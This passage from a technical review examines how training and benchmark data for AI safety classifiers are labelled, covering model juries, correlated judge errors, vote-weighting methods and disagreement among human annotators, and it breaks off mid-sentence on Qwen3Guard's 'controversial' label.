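Yu and colleagues used four open models from Chinese organisations as jurors: Qwen3-30B, GLM-4.7-30B-Flash, InternVL3.5-38B and Yi-1.5-34B. Each juror labelled every prompt safe or unsafe, and the majority vote set the final label. DeepSeek-V3.2, a 685-billion-parameter model roughly 20 times the size of each juror, broke ties.

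DeepSeek-V3.2 also assigned the categories, without a vote, so CHILLGuard's 31-way labels depend on a single model even though the fine-grained taxonomy is one of the dataset's main attractions. The model had to process at least every unsafe prompt to assign these labels, so Yu and colleagues could have asked it for a fifth safe-or-unsafe vote on those prompts with almost no extra computation.

Three annotators with experience in auditing Chinese internet content checked the jury by labelling 1,000 prompts without seeing one another's answers. The sample matched the dataset's mix of explicit, implicit and harmless prompts. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.888, and the jury's label matched the annotators' consensus on 86.4% of prompts. Yu and colleagues conclude that the jury approaches the reliability of human experts.

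That seems generous, because the two figures are on different scales. About 34% of CHILLGuard's prompts are unsafe. If the sample has the same share and both figures refer to the choice between safe and unsafe, two labellers would agree on 55% of prompts by chance. We can then convert each figure to the other scale.

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with another | About 95% | 0.888 |
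| The jury with the annotators' consensus | 86.4% | About 0.70 |

The jury's label differs from the annotators' consensus on 13.6% of prompts (plus or minus about 2 points), while two annotators differ from each other on only about 5%. If the sample represents the whole dataset, about 62,000 of CHILLGuard's 456,752 labels differ from the ones these annotators would have chosen.

The location of the mismatches matters more than their number. According to Yu and colleagues, they are concentrated among obscure, evasive prompts that depend on context, the kind CHILLGuard was built to cover. Rewritten prompts make up 24% of the dataset, so the sample should contain about 240 of them. If half of the 136 mismatches were among these, the jury would be wrong on about 28% of rewritten prompts. Yu and colleagues don't publish this breakdown, nor do they say whether the jury missed harm more often than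 it flagged innocent prompts. Missed harm would train the classifier to let implicit harm through, while false alarms would train it to block innocent prompts.

The Qwen Team also labelled Qwen3Guard's data by a vote among models, and reports an F1 above 0.9 against human labels. For comparison, a match of 86.4% gives an F1 of about 0.80 if 34% of prompts are unsafe and the errors are split evenly between false positives and false negatives. Qwen3Guard's panel may be better, but it applied a different policy to different texts, and its sample may have been easier to label.

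### GuardZoo's referrals to people

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* built the GuardZoo benchmark from nine existing datasets and relabelled all 32,460 conversations under its own 15 categories. Three models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) first labelled each conversation separately. The paper accepted a label only when all three models agreed on whether the conversation was safe and, if not, on exactly which categories it violated.

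This settled the labels for 20,133 conversations, or 62%. The other 12,327 went to a team of 20 to 30 professional annotators, who received definitions and standard examples of each category. The builders reviewed a pilot batch of 200 conversations themselves and later inspected a random sample of new labels every day.

The rule is much stricter for unsafe conversations than for safe ones. Three models can agree on a safe conversation by each answering "safe", but to agree on an unsafe one they must list the same violated categories, out of thousands of possible combinations. More than a third of GuardZoo's unsafe conversations violate several categories. Many referrals therefore probably came from disagreements about categories, and the 38% referral rate overstates how often the models disagreed about safety.

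The GuardZoo paper describes the benchmark as human-annotated, but humans annotated only 38% of the labels. It describes no human check of the labels on which all three models agreed, so the benchmark's quality depends heavily on how often the models agree on a wrong answer. Annotators who see only disputed cases can't measure this. Adding a random sample of unanimous cases to their queue would let them estimate it and would take little extra work.

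### Aegis 2.0 and the label for the response

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) used a jury of models to fill a gap left by human labels. The Nvidia dataset has 16,880 standalone prompts and 17,368 prompts with a response. At least three of the twelve annotators labelled each item, but they labelled each conversation as a whole, without labelling the response separately. If someone asks for a bomb recipe and the chatbot refuses, the conversation is unsafe because of the prompt, even though the response is safe.

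Each prompt received the label that people had given its conversation. If the conversation was labelled safe, the response was labelled safe too. If it was labelled unsafe, three models (Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral NeMo and Gemma 2 27B) voted on whether the response was safe, and the majority decided. An unsafe response received every category that any of the three models had named.

When the builders removed these votes and gave each response the label of its conversation, the classifier's F1 on responses fell from 0.753 to 0.511 on one outside test set and from 0.789 to 0.521 on another. Its scores on prompts hardly changed.

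This is good evidence that responses need their own labels, but it does not show that three jurors are better than one, because Ghosh and colleagues compared the jury with labels for something other than the response. A single model that could recognise a refusal might have produced most of the gain. Ghosh and colleagues also chose the jurors and their instructions by how well the votes matched the labels of the WildGuard classifier, whose licence prevented them from using it directly. The jury therefore reproduces some of WildGuard's judgments and may repeat its mistakes.

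### Agreement with no human labels

Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, relied on agreement alone. Five models from five companies sorted 3,133 prompts from public benchmarks to separate requests for working malicious code from requests for harmful knowledge, such as an explanation of how a keylogger records what someone types. Both kinds of request can be harmful, so the labels don't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

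All five models gave the same label to 69.3% of the prompts. This understates their agreement, because on 645 prompts at least one model returned an error or an unreadable answer. On the prompts where all five gave readable answers, they were unanimous 87% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.876.

Young and Moody required three of the five models to agree on a label and planned to exclude any prompt that fell short as ambiguous. They call the rule conservative and report that it excluded nothing. But when five models choose between two labels, one label always gets at least three votes. A prompt could fall short only if some of the models failed to answer, so the lack of exclusions doesn't show that the prompts were clear. Their breakdown appears to include a few prompts whose winning label got only two votes, which the rule should have excluded.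 A threshold of four votes would have excluded the 124 prompts that split 3–2.

Young and Moody acknowledge that no person labelled any of the prompts. The high kappa shows that five models apply the same instructions in much the same way. Those instructions included eight worked examples, which would make the answers more uniform whether or not a security expert would agree with them. Kappa also depends on the mix of labels. For one benchmark, the jury labelled all 473 prompts as requests for code, yet Fleiss' kappa was −0.001. When nearly every vote is the same, the agreement expected by chance is close to 100%, so kappa can't distinguish a reliable jury from one that always gives the same answer.

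### If jurors made independent mistakes

The usual argument for a panel comes from the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is more likely to be right as the number of voters grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty.

Suppose that in a jury like CHILLGuard's, each of the four jurors is right 85% of the time and the tie-breaker is right 90% of the time.

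- All four are right on 0.85⁴ = 52.2% of texts.
- Exactly three are right on 4 × 0.85³ × 0.15 = 36.8%.
- They split evenly on 6 × 0.85² × 0.15² = 9.8%, and the tie-breaker gets nine-tenths of these right, which adds 8.8%.

In total, the jury labels 97.8% of texts correctly, which cuts the error rate from 15% for one juror to about 2%. The large tie-breaker is needed for fewer than one text in ten. Unanimity would be almost conclusive, since all four jurors would be wrong together on only one text in 2,000.

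CHILLGuard's jury matched people on 86.4% of prompts, far below 97.8%. Its jurors may be right less than 85% of the time, but Yu and colleagues don't give their individual scores, so we can't check. Another likely reason is that the jurors make the same mistakes.

### Nine models and two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, answered 1,000 questions from each of three language inference datasets. In two of the datasets, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Each question has answers from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common answer as correct.

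For each model, Kohli made a list with a 1 for every wrong answer and a 0 for every right one, then calculated the correlation between each pair of lists. A correlation of 0 means one model's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and 1 means both fail on exactly the same questions. On the main dataset, the average over all 36 pairs was 0.391. If two jurors are each wrong on 15 texts in 100, they would both be wrong on about 2 of the 100 with independent mistakes, but on about 7 with a correlation of 0.391.

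A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into a number of effective votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of jurors and φ is the mean correlation between their errors. Averaging k independent votes divides the variance of the error by k. When errors are correlated, averaging divides it only by n_eff, so the k votes are as steady as n_eff independent ones. For the nine models, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

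| Jurors | Effective votes at a correlation of 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 1.84 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

Four jurors, the number in CHILLGuard's jury, would provide about 1.8 effective votes if they had this correlation. Adding more jurors of the same kind would never raise the number above 2.6.

The number of effective votes describes how steady an average is, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority. A simple beta-binomial model can give a rough estimate of that accuracy. Its assumptions are that texts vary in difficulty, just enough to produce a correlation of 0.391, and that jurors make independent mistakes on texts of equal difficulty. Each juror is still right 85% of the time overall.

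| Jurors who are right | Independent mistakes | Correlated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 52.2% | 68.5% |
| Three | 36.8% | 14.8% |
| Two (the tie-breaker decides) | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| One | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| None | 0.05% | 3.2% |
| **Final label correct** | **97.8%** | **90.7%** |

The panel still does better than a single model, but the error rate falls only from 15% to about 9%. Even 9% is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the tie-breaker is right on 90% of ties, which tend to be the harder texts. Most of the errors never reach the tie-breaker, because the majority is wrong on 8.5% of texts and the rule accepts its label without further review.

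The correlated jurors are also unanimous more often, on 72% of texts instead of 52%, so a builder who measured only agreement would wrongly conclude that they were the better jury.

### Unanimous and wrong

Kohli's data contain many unanimous errors. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions in the main dataset, and 90.9% of those answers were correct. If the models' mistakes had been independent, about 99.98% would have been correct. When at least one model disagreed with the others, the majority was right 63.1% of the time.

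Unanimity therefore helps decide which labels to check first, but unanimous labels still need checking. If the same 9.1% error rate applied to GuardZoo's unanimous labels, about 1,800 of them would be wrong. The true number could be much higher, because agreement among three models is a weaker test than agreement among nine, or much lower, because many harmful prompts are easier to judge than Kohli's questions.

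Kohli's results may not carry over to harm labelling, because the main dataset tests language inference and people often disagree on its questions. Fewer than a fifth of the questions had an answer that at least 80% of people chose. When people split 45 to 40, models that agree on the less popular answer appear to share an error, though they may only share a reasonable reading. Counting such answers as errors would raise the measured correlation.

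It can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models still had only 2.67 effective votes on the questions where people mostly agreed. Kohli also ran the models on RewardBench, a test in which a model chooses the better of two responses, and found 1.99 effective votes even though the panel was right 92.7% of the time. Rewording the instructions or changing the order of the labels made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

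Models newer and stronger than these nine should make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes won't necessarily overlap less. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the number of effective votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93, because the better models tended to fail on the same hard questions.

Builders can measure the overlap among their own jurors. Kohli found that the estimate stabilizes after about 200 questions. Yu and colleagues already have human labels for 1,000 prompts, so they could calculate the correlation from their four jurors' votes on those prompts. This would be far more informative than applying a figure from language inference to Chinese content policy. It would still miss any bias the jurors share with the annotators, and without human labels, a bias common to all the jurors would go undetected.

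### Weighting jurors by their reliability

An obvious improvement is to give better jurors more weight. The classic method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates each juror's reliability without needing any correct answers:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at every label.
2. For each juror, calculate how often it says "harmful" on texts that the current guess marks as harmful, and how often on those marked harmless.
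3. Use these rates to calculate a new probability that each text is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose step 2 shows that juror A labels 90% of harmful texts and 5% of harmless ones as "harmful", while B and C each give that label to 60% of harmful texts and 30% of harmless ones. About 30% of all texts are harmful. On a new text, A votes "harmful" and the other two vote "harmless".

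The majority label would be "harmless". The Dawid-Skene method instead multiplies the share of harmful texts by the chance of seeing these votes on a harmful text, which gives 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.043. The same calculation for harmless texts gives 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.017. The probability of harm is 0.043 / (0.043 + 0.017), or about 72%, so the reliable juror's vote outweighs those of the two weak ones.

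The multiplication is valid only if the jurors make independent mistakes on texts with the same true label. If B and C nearly always make the same mistakes, their two votes provide little more information than one, but the method counts them as two independent votes. The first guess can make this worse, because jurors that make the same mistakes often form the majority. Step 2 then rates them as accurate and lowers the rating of a juror that correctly disagreed.

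Kohli tested the method on all four datasets.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best single model | Prediction for independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (inference) | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (explanations) | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (preference) | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The method helped only on AlphaNLI, where it closed 0.8 points (10.5%) of the 7.6-point gap between the majority vote and the prediction. Weighting each model by its measured accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers, did no better. A third method, which weights models by how their errors correlate, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

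These results cover only the methods that Kohli tested, so another method might do better. On MNLI, at least one of the nine models was right on 949 of the 1,000 questions, but it is difficult to know which model is right on which question. The tested methods differed little from a simple majority vote, which suggests spending money on human labels before cleverer voting.

### The case for panels

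On three of the four datasets, the best single model clearly beat the full panel, and on the fourth they were practically level. But a builder needs correct answers to know which model is best. On MNLI, the nine models averaged 67.5%, and their majority vote scored 4.5 points higher. A builder who has no human labels and picks a model at random should therefore expect to do worse than the panel. With a few hundred human labels, the builder can compare the models first and may not need a panel.

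This helps reconcile Kohli's result with *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga and colleagues, 2024), the paper that made model juries popular. According to Kohli, that paper found that panels of smaller, varied models beat single large judges on six datasets, but compared the panels with the average judge, not the best one.

A panel is also less vulnerable than a single model to unusable answers. In Young and Moody's experiment, one model failed to give a usable answer on 430 prompts, or 13.7%. If it had been the only labeller, those prompts would have had no label.

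Builders often choose models from different companies in the hope that their mistakes will differ. Young and Moody rely on this argument, and GuardZoo's builders give it as their reason for using models from three companies. Kohli's data offer little support for it. Pairs of models from the same company had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

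Chen and colleagues tested panel diversity on harmful content. They had five chatbots answer 5,000 prompts, then had panels of three small models vote on whether each response was harmful. The 20 mixed panels were every possible trio from a pool of six models. The uniform panel was three copies of Llama 3.1 8B, whose votes could differ only because of randomness in text generation.

| Chatbot | Precision, mixed | Precision, uniform | F1, mixed | F1, uniform |
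|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | **52.5** | 43.6 | 42.2 | **46.4** |
| GLM-4-32B | **28.7** | 23.6 | **32.5** | 32.3 |
| phi-4 | 8.6 | **8.9** | 11.4 | **13.8** |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.1 | **32.8** | 29.6 | **35.2** |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0 | **34.0** | **39.4** | 35.3 |

The figures for mixed panels are medians over the 20 panels. Mixed panels had higher precision for two of the five chatbots, and the uniform panel had a higher F1 for three. This is a poor result for diversity, since the errors of three copies of one model should be about as correlated as possible.

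But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of model quality. The six models differed widely in quality, so a typical mixed panel may have included a weaker model than Llama. Comparing the mixed panels with three copies of each of the six models would separate the two effects. The labels treated as correct came from a larger model, Qwen3-235B, so the scores measure agreement with that model. Another model agreed with Qwen3-235B's labels on 99 of 100 responses, but only nine of those 100 were harmful according to either model.

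A mixed panel can catch harmful text that copies of a single model miss. One prompt asked phi-4 for a story in which girls laugh at a boy as he cries and begs. All three copies of Llama voted "safe" on the response. In a mixed panel, Llama again voted "safe", but Qwen3-8B and a small Gemma model voted "harmful", which matched the reference label. Chen and colleagues also found that the share of harmful responses rose with each additional "harmful" vote, most sharply between one vote and two. The number of "harmful" votes is therefore useful for ranking texts for human review, even when it is a bad estimate of the probability of harm.

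### Keeping only the texts on which jurors agree

Some builders treat disagreement as a sign of a bad example and delete the example, which makes the remaining labels more accurate. In Kohli's main dataset, keeping only the unanimous questions would raise label accuracy from 72% to 91% but remove two-thirds of the questions.

The remaining texts are also easier. Jurors tend to agree on explicit harm and split on implicit harm, so the deletions mostly remove the examples that are hardest to obtain. For example, if the jury is unanimous on 90% of the explicit prompts and 40% of the implicit ones, keeping only unanimous prompts removes 10% of the explicit prompts and 60% of the implicit ones.

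| | Explicit prompts | Implicit prompts | Implicit share | Score of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 700 | 300 | 30% | 87.5% |
| After deletion | 630 | 120 | 16% | 91.0% |

The last column assumes a classifier that is right on 95% of explicit prompts and 70% of implicit ones. Its score rises by 3.5 points even though the classifier itself is unchanged. The real increase would probably be larger, because the 120 remaining implicit prompts are the ones whose harm was obvious enough for every juror to detect. In a training set, the same deletion would leave the classifier with fewer than half of its implicit examples.

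Deleting disputed texts also removes evidence that might have exposed a problem, while the texts that every juror mislabelled stay in the dataset and make up a larger share of it. A classifier that makes the same mistakes as the jurors would be marked right on these mislabelled texts.

CHILLGuard's majority rule keeps disputed prompts, though with less reliable labels. GuardZoo refers them to people, which produces better labels but required 12,327 human decisions. A compromise that takes less human work is to keep every text and publish the votes, as Young and Moody do. A user who wants only unanimous prompts can then drop the roughly 300 of their 1,554 code requests that had less support, and a user who wants difficult cases can start with those.

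## What can human annotators settle, and what happens where they disagree?

When a jury of models labels the texts, people decide the ones on which the models disagree and check a sample of the ones on which they agree. Dataset builders usually treat the human label as correct in both cases, but human annotators also disagree with each other, sometimes on a third of the texts.

### How people label a text

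*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) describes MuDAS, a dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each comment's dialect decided whether it was sexist.

1. The researchers wrote guidelines for each dialect. These define sexism, describe eight types of it and five kinds of comment that mention women without being sexist, and contrast similar comments that have different labels.
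2. They ran three pilot rounds to choose the annotators. The first round accepted anyone living in the country, and some of those people's labels differed sharply from the rest. Later rounds also required citizenship and birth there.
3. The annotators worked in sessions of about 60 comments.
4. Each session included hidden test comments with an obvious label. The annotators got 98.3% of these right on average.
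5. Later sessions each repeated one comment from an earlier batch, to test whether annotators agreed with themselves.
6. The majority set the final label, and the dataset also keeps the three individual labels.

Annotators gave a repeated comment a different label 6.6% of the time. The three annotators split on 34.1% of comments, so any two of them disagreed on about 23% on average. Annotators' inconsistency with their own earlier labels therefore explains less than a third of the disagreement, unless they remembered those labels when they saw a comment again. Annotators also differed in how readily they labelled comments sexist. One Moroccan annotator gave that label to 33% of comments and another to 55%.

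Other builders use adjudication, in which someone else decides the disputed cases. Of the hate-speech datasets in the survey *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), 48 use a simple majority, 27 bring in more annotators, 8 hold meetings and 9 discard disputed texts.

Good guidelines can prevent many disagreements. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and gave each group different instructions for labelling the same 200 tweets.

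| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Giving annotators the short definition worked no better than asking for their personal opinions. A taxonomy with one line per category may therefore leave annotators to decide most of the policy themselves.

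### Raw agreement and kappa when harm is rare

The annotators agreed 73.9% of the time, but the kappa is only 0.20. They called most of the tweets harmless, so two people labelling at random at the same rates would agree about 67% of the time.

The gap widens as harmful texts become rarer. Suppose two annotators label 10,000 texts. Each correctly labels 95% of the harmful texts and 95% of the harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent.

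| | Half the texts are harmful | 2% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "harmful" | 4,525 | 205 |
| Only one says "harmful" | 950 | 950 |
| Both say "harmless" | 4,525 | 8,845 |
| Raw agreement | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50.0% | 87.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Gwet's AC1 is an alternative to kappa that assumes less chance agreement when one label dominates. If π is the average share of texts that annotators call harmful, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π). In the right-hand column, π is 0.068, so chance agreement is 12.7%.

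The annotators are equally good in both columns, but when only 2% of texts are harmful, one person's "harmful" label is unreliable. Each annotator labels 680 texts "harmful" and is right about 190 of them, or 28%. The low kappa reflects this unreliability, which does not show up in AC1. When both annotators label a text "harmful", they are right 88% of the time.

The choice of statistic matters less in MuDAS, where 42% of comments are sexist. Fleiss' kappa is 0.53 and AC1 is 0.56. For a dataset with rare harms, the counts in the first three rows are more informative than either statistic alone.

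### Relabelling WildGuardMix

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six students relabel difficult prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset behind the WildGuard classifier. To find these prompts, the researchers trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the English training data, ran them on the rest, and kept prompts with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of the selected prompts were adversarial, meaning they disguise a request, for instance as role-play.

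The students practised on 30 shared prompts, and the researchers then finalised the guidelines. For each new prompt, a student wrote one sentence about what the user wanted and chose one of four grades from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". The students couldn't see the original label. The dataset has 1,724 labels for 1,275 prompts. The researchers merged the four grades into two for comparison.

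The students agreed with the original labels on 72.5% of all the prompts. They changed another 15.2% from safe to harmful and the remaining 12.3% from harmful to safe.

Label changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts (18.7%) than among the others (7.0%). This difference suggests that disguised harmful prompts were often labelled safe originally. The paper describes these figures as shares of the originally safe prompts, but they appear to be shares of all prompts in each group. Weighting them by group size gives 0.701 × 18.7 + 0.299 × 7.0 = 15.2, which matches the overall figure.

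The researchers selected only borderline prompts, so these results don't show that 27.5% of WildGuardMix is mislabelled. The new labels are also uncertain. On the 225 prompts that more than one student labelled, kappa was 0.55. If the students called about half of those prompts harmful, two of them would disagree about 22% of the time, nearly as often as the new labels differed from the original ones.

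Ferrao and colleagues also trained the same classifier on the same prompts with each set of labels. The average F1 was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the students' labels. It rose to 0.822 when the classifier also learned from the students' sentences about intent. The paper's other scores have margins of error of about ±0.012, so the evidence that the new labels are better is fairly weak, and the evidence for having annotators write down the intent is a little stronger.

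### Mistakes, unclear policies and differing values

Much of the research on the causes of disagreement uses DICES. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers later removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. In-house safety experts also labelled each conversation.

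Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, used DICES to separate three causes of disagreement that need different remedies.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | An annotator marks a conversation unsafe because the user was hostile, although the task is to judge only the chatbot's reply | Better instructions, training and checks |
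| Unclear policy | The chatbot changes the subject instead of rejecting a harmful remark, and the policy doesn't cover this | Revise the policy |
| Differing values | Two groups of annotators consistently judge the same kind of reply differently | Decide whose judgment the dataset should follow |

Their method infers an annotator's rules from the labels alone. A model marks which of several hundred features each conversation has, such as "the user asks for advice" or "the chatbot changes the subject". A simple algorithm then looks for combinations of features that predict when the annotator labels a conversation "unsafe". The researchers compare the resulting rules with rules learned from the experts' labels.

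The method needs no extra work from annotators, but each set of rules comes from at most 350 labels, so some rules may be flukes. Oesterling and colleagues also report using labels from all 123 raters, which would include the 19 that Aroyo and colleagues had removed. The examples Oesterling and colleagues give show annotators being stricter than the experts, which is less common. The experts called 30% of conversations unsafe that the majority of raters called safe, and the reverse happened in only 4%.

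It is also hard to tell whether annotators disagree because a policy is unclear or because their values differ. Oesterling and colleagues treat annotators' objections to a change of subject as a sign of an unclear policy. Elsewhere they find that millennials objected more than older raters when a chatbot responded to a flat-earth believer by asking about Mount Everest, and they treat this as a difference in values. Both readings are reasonable. A clearer rule would determine the label, but whoever writes it would have to side with one of the two groups.

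One way to test whether annotators disagree by mistake is to compare the words they based their labels on. In HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, three crowd workers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that in 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, the only dispute was between "hateful" and "offensive". In these disputes, the highlights of annotators who chose different labels overlapped slightly more than those of annotators who agreed (0.586 and 0.568, where 1 means identical words), though the difference was not significant. If misreading had caused the disputes, the overlap should have been lower. The annotators seem to have noticed the same words but disagreed about when an offensive post becomes hateful. Many of these disputes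 would disappear in a binary dataset whose policy counts both hateful and offensive posts as harmful.

Giving annotators the exact rule doesn't remove all disagreement. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, annotators saw each text beside the rule it might break. Their individual answers matched the dataset's labels 88.1% of the time for the original prompts, 82.8% for refined prompts and 72.6% for responses. A model wrote those labels, so some of the mismatches may be the model's mistakes.

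### How much raters' backgrounds matter

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts were anti-Black. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), and people who thought hate speech does serious harm rated them as more racist (0.53). Race had a smaller effect. Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants 3.59. More conservative participants tended to rate harmless posts in African American English as more toxic.

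A second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, found weaker associations in the same direction for anti-Black posts. Its setup is closer to how builders normally collect labels, so the first study's correlations probably overstate the effect on a typical dataset.

Recent work also finds that raters' traits have small effects on average. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed traits to act in combination. A share of 2.3% corresponds to a correlation of only 0.15. This doesn't contradict Sap and colleagues' first study, which averaged each person's ratings over five posts on one subject and measured beliefs about that same subject.

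The other follow-ups also make it hard to predict labels from demographics:

- *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports low agreement in DICES but only a weak link to demographics. An earlier analysis, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), found that race, gender and age matter mainly in combination.
- In *Who and What?* (2026), only two annotator characteristics predicted toxicity ratings in all three splits of the data. These were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the post and whether they wanted it removed. Both are so close to the rating itself that they hardly explain it.
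- *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares members of a targeted group with outsiders. Outsiders saw less toxicity than members did in content about Asian people, and more in content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women.

The last result means that a builder can't correct for missing groups by making every label a little stricter. It is more practical to recruit annotators who know the subject where background is likely to matter. Annotators for *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asia, disagreed more about culturally specific content than about generic topics.

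Models are not yet a good substitute for human annotators. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) tested whether models could reproduce the safety judgments of people with different cultural values, and cautions against replacing human raters with them. The fine-tuned models in the test had at most 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. Even with human annotators, more than half of the datasets in the *Web(er) of Hate* survey (78) report no demographics, so readers often can't tell whose judgments the labels reflect.

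Recruiting people from a targeted group also means asking them to read abuse aimed at that group. Muhumuza and colleagues argue that this is psychologically harmful and call for fair pay, content warnings, voluntary participation and mental-health support, but they don't measure the harm. Exposure is easier to estimate. Each MuDAS annotator read about 2,550 comments, and roughly two in five comments in the finished dataset are sexist. Random posts contain far less abuse, so searching for abusive posts makes labelling more efficient but more unpleasant for annotators.

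Some projects have basic safeguards for annotators. Aroyo and colleagues told raters before they signed up that the conversations were adversarial, and Ferrao and colleagues let students skip any prompt. Students flagged most of the 11% of labels that the researchers removed, but the flag also covered nonsensical and repeated prompts, so it doesn't show how often students skipped something upsetting.

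### One policy or a spread of judgments

Röttger and colleagues distinguish two aims for a dataset. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply one written policy, and researchers treat disagreement as a sign that someone misapplied the policy or that it needs revision. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, and researchers treat disagreement as a result worth keeping. Röttger and colleagues don't prefer either in general, but they object that many datasets choose neither, and so represent neither a clear policy nor a population's views.

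The case for a single policy is that a moderation system has to make a decision, and users should be able to read and challenge the rule behind it. But a majority vote discards the minority's view and can make a 2–1 split look like a certainty, which is a reason to keep the full spread of annotators' answers. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when people consistently disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct training target and any single label is only an approximation.

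A soft label puts this into practice. If two of three annotators say "harmful", the target is 2/3 instead of 1. For a predicted probability of harm *p*, the training loss is

loss = −(2/3) × log *p* − (1/3) × log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *p* is 2/3. A confident prediction of 0.95 has a loss of 1.03 under the soft label and only 0.05 under the majority label, so soft labels discourage false certainty.

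Soft labels have had modest effects. In MuDAS, they raised the average F1 over both classes from 0.765 to 0.774 and reduced the average error in the predicted share of "sexist" votes from 25 percentage points to 23. Predictions moved closer to the annotators' votes on disputed comments but further from them on unanimous ones. A model with a separate output for each annotator performed about as well. Neither method reliably identified which comments people would dispute.

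Muhumuza and colleagues found that neither soft labels nor separate outputs for each annotator improved accuracy on HateXplain. With majority labels, their model was right on 80% of the posts on which annotators agreed and 58% of disputed ones. Soft labels left both figures unchanged, and separate outputs lowered accuracy on disputed posts to 55%. These scores count the majority label as correct, which is an odd way to test methods meant to preserve the minority's view. On a 2–1 split, the three annotators would themselves average only 67%. Both methods did make the model less confident when it confused hateful and offensive posts. Its average confidence in these errors fell from 0.71 to 0.65 with soft labels and to 0.50 with separate outputs.

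Three votes are also too few to measure a spread of opinion. Suppose 30% of a population would call a text harmful. Three random members would all say "harmless" 34% of the time, and a majority of the three would say "harmful" 22% of the time. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, studied this problem with images. Training on the individual votes one at a time worked better than training on their average when each image had only a few votes, but the two methods performed equally well with the full set of votes.

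Restricting people to two answers loses information too. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) analyses 501,540 ratings of comments. Raters said the comment should be allowed in 57.3% of the ratings and that it depends on the context in 27.3%. The study's binary measure counts both answers as "not moderated", so someone who saw only that measure would think raters were content to leave the comment up in 84.6% of cases.

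The prescriptive approach seems better for a guard model that enforces a written policy, because a tenant whose prompt it blocks needs a rule to appeal to rather than a survey of annotators' opinions. The individual votes are still worth publishing because they show where the policy is unclear.

### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard's third label is a compromise between these two positions. The Qwen Team had few examples of controversial texts, so it used classifiers to find more:

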